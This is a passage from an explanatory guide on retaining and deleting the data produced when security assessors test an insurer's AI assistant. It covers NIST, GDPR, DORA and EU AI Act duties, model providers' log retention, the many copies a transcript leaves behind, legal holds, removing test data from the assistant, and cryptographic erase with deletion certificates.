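If testing could expose personal data to unauthorized people, Scarfone and colleagues suggest considering a separate copy of the system filled with false data. They warn that such copies usually differ from the live system, so testers can miss vulnerabilities. For instance, a copy of the claims tool built from the code repository would not have passed on the home address. Testing the live system with invented claims avoids most of the privacy risk and can still reveal that kind of fault.

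### Leaks and protection

Testers' material has leaked before. In December 2020, the security company FireEye disclosed that attackers had stolen the tools its testers used on customers' systems. In July 2022, HackerOne, which passes outside researchers' vulnerability reports to companies, disclosed that an employee had read some of those reports and sent the findings to customers under another name to claim rewards. Both cases involved conventional security testing rather than AI assessments. They are not evidence of how often such leaks happen, since a testing company has little reason to publicise one.

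Scarfone and colleagues recommend keeping assessment data encrypted, off the everyday network, and open only to people whose role requires it. On a laptop, opening the encrypted data should require a separate login from the computer's. For the insurer, this could mean one encrypted folder that three named people can open.

HackerOne's access logs showed that only one employee had opened all the reports in question. Encryption would not have stopped that employee, who had legitimate access. The insurer's folder should therefore also log who opens each file, and the three people with access should not be able to edit that log.

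### What the rules require

In NIST's 2008 testing guide, Scarfone and colleagues say the parties should agree in the assessment plan how the assessors will store data during the work, how it will be stored afterwards, and how the assessors will send it and remove it from their systems. They set no retention period, but say the plan or the rules of engagement should specify one if the organisation has no rule of its own. Some organisations bar outside assessors from the data as soon as they submit the final report. In that case, a qualified person from the organisation should check the deletion.

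Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what the purpose requires (data minimisation) and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires (storage limitation). The regulation doesn't give a number of days either. An outside assessor who handles customers' data on the insurer's behalf will usually be a "processor". Under Article 28, the contract must then require the assessor to delete or return the data when the service ends, as the insurer chooses, and to delete existing copies unless the law requires keeping them. A processor also needs the insurer's written authorisation before bringing in another processor, so an assessor will probably need permission before pasting customers' conversations into an outside chatbot.

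The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets more specific rules for large financial firms and requires some of them to have testers attack their live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details and follows the TIBER-EU method. An insurer normally has to be tested only if it meets several size thresholds, including annual premiums above €1.5 billion, and at least one higher threshold, such as premiums above €3 billion. The supervising authority can still exempt an insurer that meets them.

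At the end of such a test, the testers and the intelligence provider must securely delete any passwords and keys they compromised and tell the firm which accounts were affected. They must also store and dispose of other data securely. The regulation sets no retention period for that data, but its deadlines imply a minimum. The testers have four weeks after the attack phase to submit their report, and up to ten weeks to replay the attack with the firm's defenders. If they deleted their logs when they submitted the report, they could have nothing to replay from. Once the authority confirms that both sides' reports are complete, the firm has eight weeks to send its summary and its plan for fixes. If that confirmation came in week ten, someone might need the evidence until week 18.

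The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which take effect in stages, require providers to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Organisations that use these systems have a similar duty. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. These rules do not require an assessor to keep raw scans or private copies of transcripts.

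The insurer's assistant may not be high-risk. For insurance, the Act lists systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health cover, and this assistant answers questions about burst pipes. If the duty did apply, removing the assessor's test conversations from the insurer's logs could breach it, so labelling them as tests would be safer.

### Reasons to keep data

Deleting data early can remove records that are needed later. Scarfone and colleagues point out that testers can verify a fix only by repeating the original test exactly. They also recommend keeping a timestamped log of every test, partly because testers can use it to answer accusations that they disrupted a system. If the insurer's claims system crashed at 3 p.m. on November 16, the log would show whether the assessor was sending requests at the time. The insurer can also compare findings over several years to see whether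 it is fixing problems faster.

AI systems add another reason to keep transcripts. If the vendor replaces the large model in January, nobody can retest the November version, and the saved transcript may be the only evidence that the model repeated a link in 12 of 40 replies.

Most of these needs don't require customers' personal data. A retest needs the questions, settings, versions and expected results. The 40 replies can be limited to invented customers, so keeping them for a year carries little privacy risk. But a transcript with a real person's details could harm someone if it leaked. Once the insurer has accepted the finding, the assessor can usually replace those details with a description, such as "a plumber's mobile number", and delete the original.

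Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the activity log record the date and time, the assessor, the testing and target machines, the tool, the command and any comments. In a test of an AI assistant, the command is often the text of a question, which could include personal data. The log can give the question's checklist number instead.

### An example retention schedule

The periods below are examples that the insurer and the assessor could change. None comes from a law or standard. The owner is the person responsible for making sure the data is deleted.

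| Data | Owner | Period | What starts the period | Deletion method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of leaked passwords and keys | Assessor's team leader | 1 day | The insurer confirms which credential leaked | Destroy the encryption key for the folder |
| Transcripts and logs with real people's data | Insurer's privacy officer | 30 days | The insurer accepts the report | Destroy the folder's key, then delete each outside copy |
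| Transcripts with only invented data | Assessor's team leader | 12 months | The insurer accepts the report | Destroy the folder's key |
| System instructions | Head of the assistant team | 90 days | The insurer accepts the report | Delete the assessor's copies |
| Architecture diagrams | Assessor's team leader | 30 days | The insurer accepts the report | Delete the assessor's copies; shred printouts |
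| Scan output | Head of IT operations | 90 days | A retest confirms the fixes | Destroy the folder's key |
| Activity log | Assessor's team leader | 2 years | Testing ends | Delete the log and its backups |
| Saved replies for detecting model changes | Head of the assistant team | 90 days | The insurer stops using the model | Delete from the test account |
| Final report and inventory | Head of security | 3 years | The insurer accepts the report | Delete both versions; recall copies from outside readers |
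| Test data in the assistant | Head of the assistant team | 1 day | Testing ends | Remove from every store, then check each one |
| Deletion records | Insurer's privacy officer | 3 years | The last deletion | Delete the file |

A trigger may be delayed or never happen. If the insurer and the assessor argue over the report for a year, the 30-day period for personal data does not start during that year. The schedule therefore also needs a final date, such as six months after testing ends. A similar limit on scan output would prevent one unfixed server from delaying deletion of the whole file.

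The insurer should hold most of the long-term records. It needs the inventory to maintain the assistant, and an assessor that keeps reports on 50 clients becomes an attractive target for attackers. The assessor may still have good reason to keep the activity log, since it could be the only defence against a claim for damage.

### Eight copies of one transcript

Suppose that on November 12 the assistant answers a test question by quoting a repair firm's guide, and the reply includes a plumber's private mobile number. The assessor saves the transcript as evidence. The insurer accepts the report on December 1, so under the example schedule the assessor deletes the transcript on December 31, but by then there may be at least seven other copies.

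| Copy | How it arose | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's laptop | The assessor saved the conversation | December 31 |
| Testing tool's log | The tool recorded the same traffic | When someone deletes the log |
| Team chat | A colleague pasted in the reply to ask a question | When someone deletes the message, or the chat service does |
| Laptop backup | The company backs up laptops every night and keeps each backup for 35 days | About February 4, 2027 |
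| Insurer's logs, and the analytics company's copy | The assistant logs every conversation | When the insurer's and the analytics company's own periods end |
| Logs of the assistant's model vendor | The vendor's model wrote the reply | December 12, if the vendor keeps logs for 30 days |
| Logs of an outside model | The assessor had it summarise the transcripts on November 24 | December 24, if that provider keeps logs for 30 days |
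| Embeddings | The assessor built a searchable index of the transcripts | When someone deletes the index |

Software can sometimes reconstruct short passages from embeddings, the numbers that an index uses to search transcripts by meaning, and many indexes also store the original text. The assessor should therefore treat an index as another copy of the transcripts.

The 30-day figure for model providers does not apply to all data. As of November 2026, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for its API for up to 30 days by default. It keeps uploaded files and searchable document stores until the customer deletes them, and a deleted store stays on its servers for another 30 days. If the assessor built the index there and deleted it on December 31, it would remain until January 30. Data that a model passes to another company's MCP server is subject to that company's retention terms.

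Test transcripts may also be kept longer than ordinary ones. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the standard period for API users. But if Anthropic's automated checks flag a conversation as breaking its usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the scores from those checks for up to seven. An ordinary question about a burst pipe is unlikely to be flagged, but a file of attack attempts from the later tests could be. If the assessor asked Anthropic's model to summarise such a file on November 24, Anthropic could keep a copy until November 2028.

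The assessor's own software may also retain data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a Compliance API that captures transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, even when the tool runs on a user's own machine. Those transcripts last six years unless the organisation has set a different period. An assessor who used the tool to sort the insurer's logs could therefore delete every file on the laptop and still leave a transcript of the work in the testing company's account.

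Some providers offer zero data retention, an agreement not to store prompts and replies after answering a request. This greatly reduces the problem but has exceptions. OpenAI requires customers to get approval first, and several features store data even under the agreement. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has kept prompts and replies from its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days since June 9, 2026, even for customers who otherwise have zero retention. Anthropic says it does this because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

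In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a different approach to the same problem, called Private Safety Processing. The system looks for patterns of misuse across requests without OpenAI retaining the content. It sends OpenAI only what Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) calls "a narrowly defined safety signal". Customers have to set up their own storage for the system, and the assessor may need to add that storage to the list of copies.

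The provider's terms changed twice within three months in 2026, so the assessor should save a dated copy on the day of use. More simply, the assessor can remove the plumber's number before sending the transcript anywhere, or analyse the transcript with a model on their own machine.

### When a court stops deletion

OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to keep data longer when the law requires it. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. It covered most ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans or API customers with zero data retention.

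OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on September 26, 2025, but the company still had to keep the data it had already saved. An assessor who sent a transcript through the ordinary API on June 2, 2025 could have expected OpenAI to delete it by July 2, but OpenAI would still have had it in September, and the assessor could not have had it deleted. Customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their data.

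The insurer could face a similar duty, known as a legal hold, if a customer sued over a leaked claim. Its schedule should name who can suspend deletion and who can resume it. The hold should also list the files it covers. For a lawsuit over a leak on November 14, these might be the activity log and that week's transcripts, while staff could still delete the scan output from an unrelated server on the usual date. Without such a list, staff may suspend all deletion and forget to resume it.

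### Test data left in the assistant

The assessor also leaves data in the system under test. Scarfone and colleagues say that assessors who install tools on a client's machine should remove the tools and any files the tools created. Assessors of an AI assistant have more places to check, because they may have added invented claims to the claims system, test passages to the document store, and test preferences to the assistant's memory.

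If the assessor leaves behind a test passage saying that the insurer covers flood damage up to €1 million, the assistant could later quote it to a real customer. Deleting the original document may not be enough, because the vector database could still hold the passage and its embedding. The assessor should check the database directly rather than ask the assistant, which might not mention a passage that is still there.

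Restoring a backup can also bring back deleted data. The European Commission's rules for DORA tests require procedures for restoring backups that may contain the testers' tools. The insurer could apply the same idea to test data by keeping a list of everything the assessor added, with the date of removal. If it restores the document store from a November backup, it can use the list to remove the test passages again.

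### Deletion methods and proof

Emptying a computer's recycle bin normally removes only the reference to a file, so recovery software may still find the contents. NIST's current guidance on erasing data is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), which replaced the 2014 edition. Its July 2025 draft distinguishes three methods. "Clear" protects against simple recovery through the device's normal interface. "Purge" makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory but may leave the device usable. "Destroy" also makes recovery infeasible and leaves the device unable to store data.

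Overwriting a single file is unreliable on a modern laptop. A drive may have 1,024 GB of physical storage but make only 900 GB accessible to the user, so old data can survive in the other 124 GB. The draft therefore recommends erasing a whole device over erasing part of it. This is inconvenient for an assessor who wants to delete only one client's transcripts.

The assessor can get around this by encrypting each folder with its own key from the start. Destroying that key makes the folder's contents unreadable within a fraction of a second. The draft calls this cryptographic erase and says it may be the only way to purge cloud storage, where customers can't reach the physical drives. With a separate key for each row of the retention schedule, the assessor could delete personal data in December and keep the invented transcripts for another 11 months.

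The method works only if every copy of the key is gone, including backups, because any remaining copy would make the data readable again. It is unsuitable if someone stored sensitive data before turning encryption on, because unencrypted traces may remain. NIST (2025) reports that the final edition added guidance on when organisations may rely on keys managed outside the device, as cloud customers often do. SNIA, a storage industry association, lists a more specific standard for cloud storage (IEEE 2883.2) as under development.

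After erasing a device, the assessor can complete a certificate. NIST's draft suggests recording the device's model and serial number, the erasure method, the tool and its version, and who verified the result, how and when. Verification means checking that the tool finished without errors, and validation means then judging whether the sensitive data is gone. For example, a tool can finish without errors after overwriting only the 900 GB it could reach, but the result should still fail validation if the rest of the device might contain transcripts.

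A certificate for the laptop is good evidence that the laptop was erased, but it doesn't cover the team chat, the testing tool's log or the outside model. Similarly, NIST's draft notes that an organisation's certificates show that it erased particular devices, but not that it erased every device it should have. The insurer should therefore ask for a list with an entry for each copy. The laptop's entry could refer to the certificate, while the best available entry for the outside model may be "the provider's terms on November 24 gave 30 days".

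A hash can't prove deletion either. If the assessor keeps the hash of a deleted transcript and a file later appears online, a matching hash would show that a copy survived. Without a match, the file could still be the same transcript with one comma changed. A hash is more useful for files that the insurer keeps. In a later dispute, it can show that nobody has altered a file since the assessor hashed it, as long as the hash was stored where the other party couldn't change it.

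The insurer can test one part of the deletion in February, after the last laptop backup should have expired, by asking the assessor to try to restore the transcript of November 12. If the file opens, either the backup lasted longer than 35 days or a copy of the key survived, and the assessor can correct the schedule before the next assessment.
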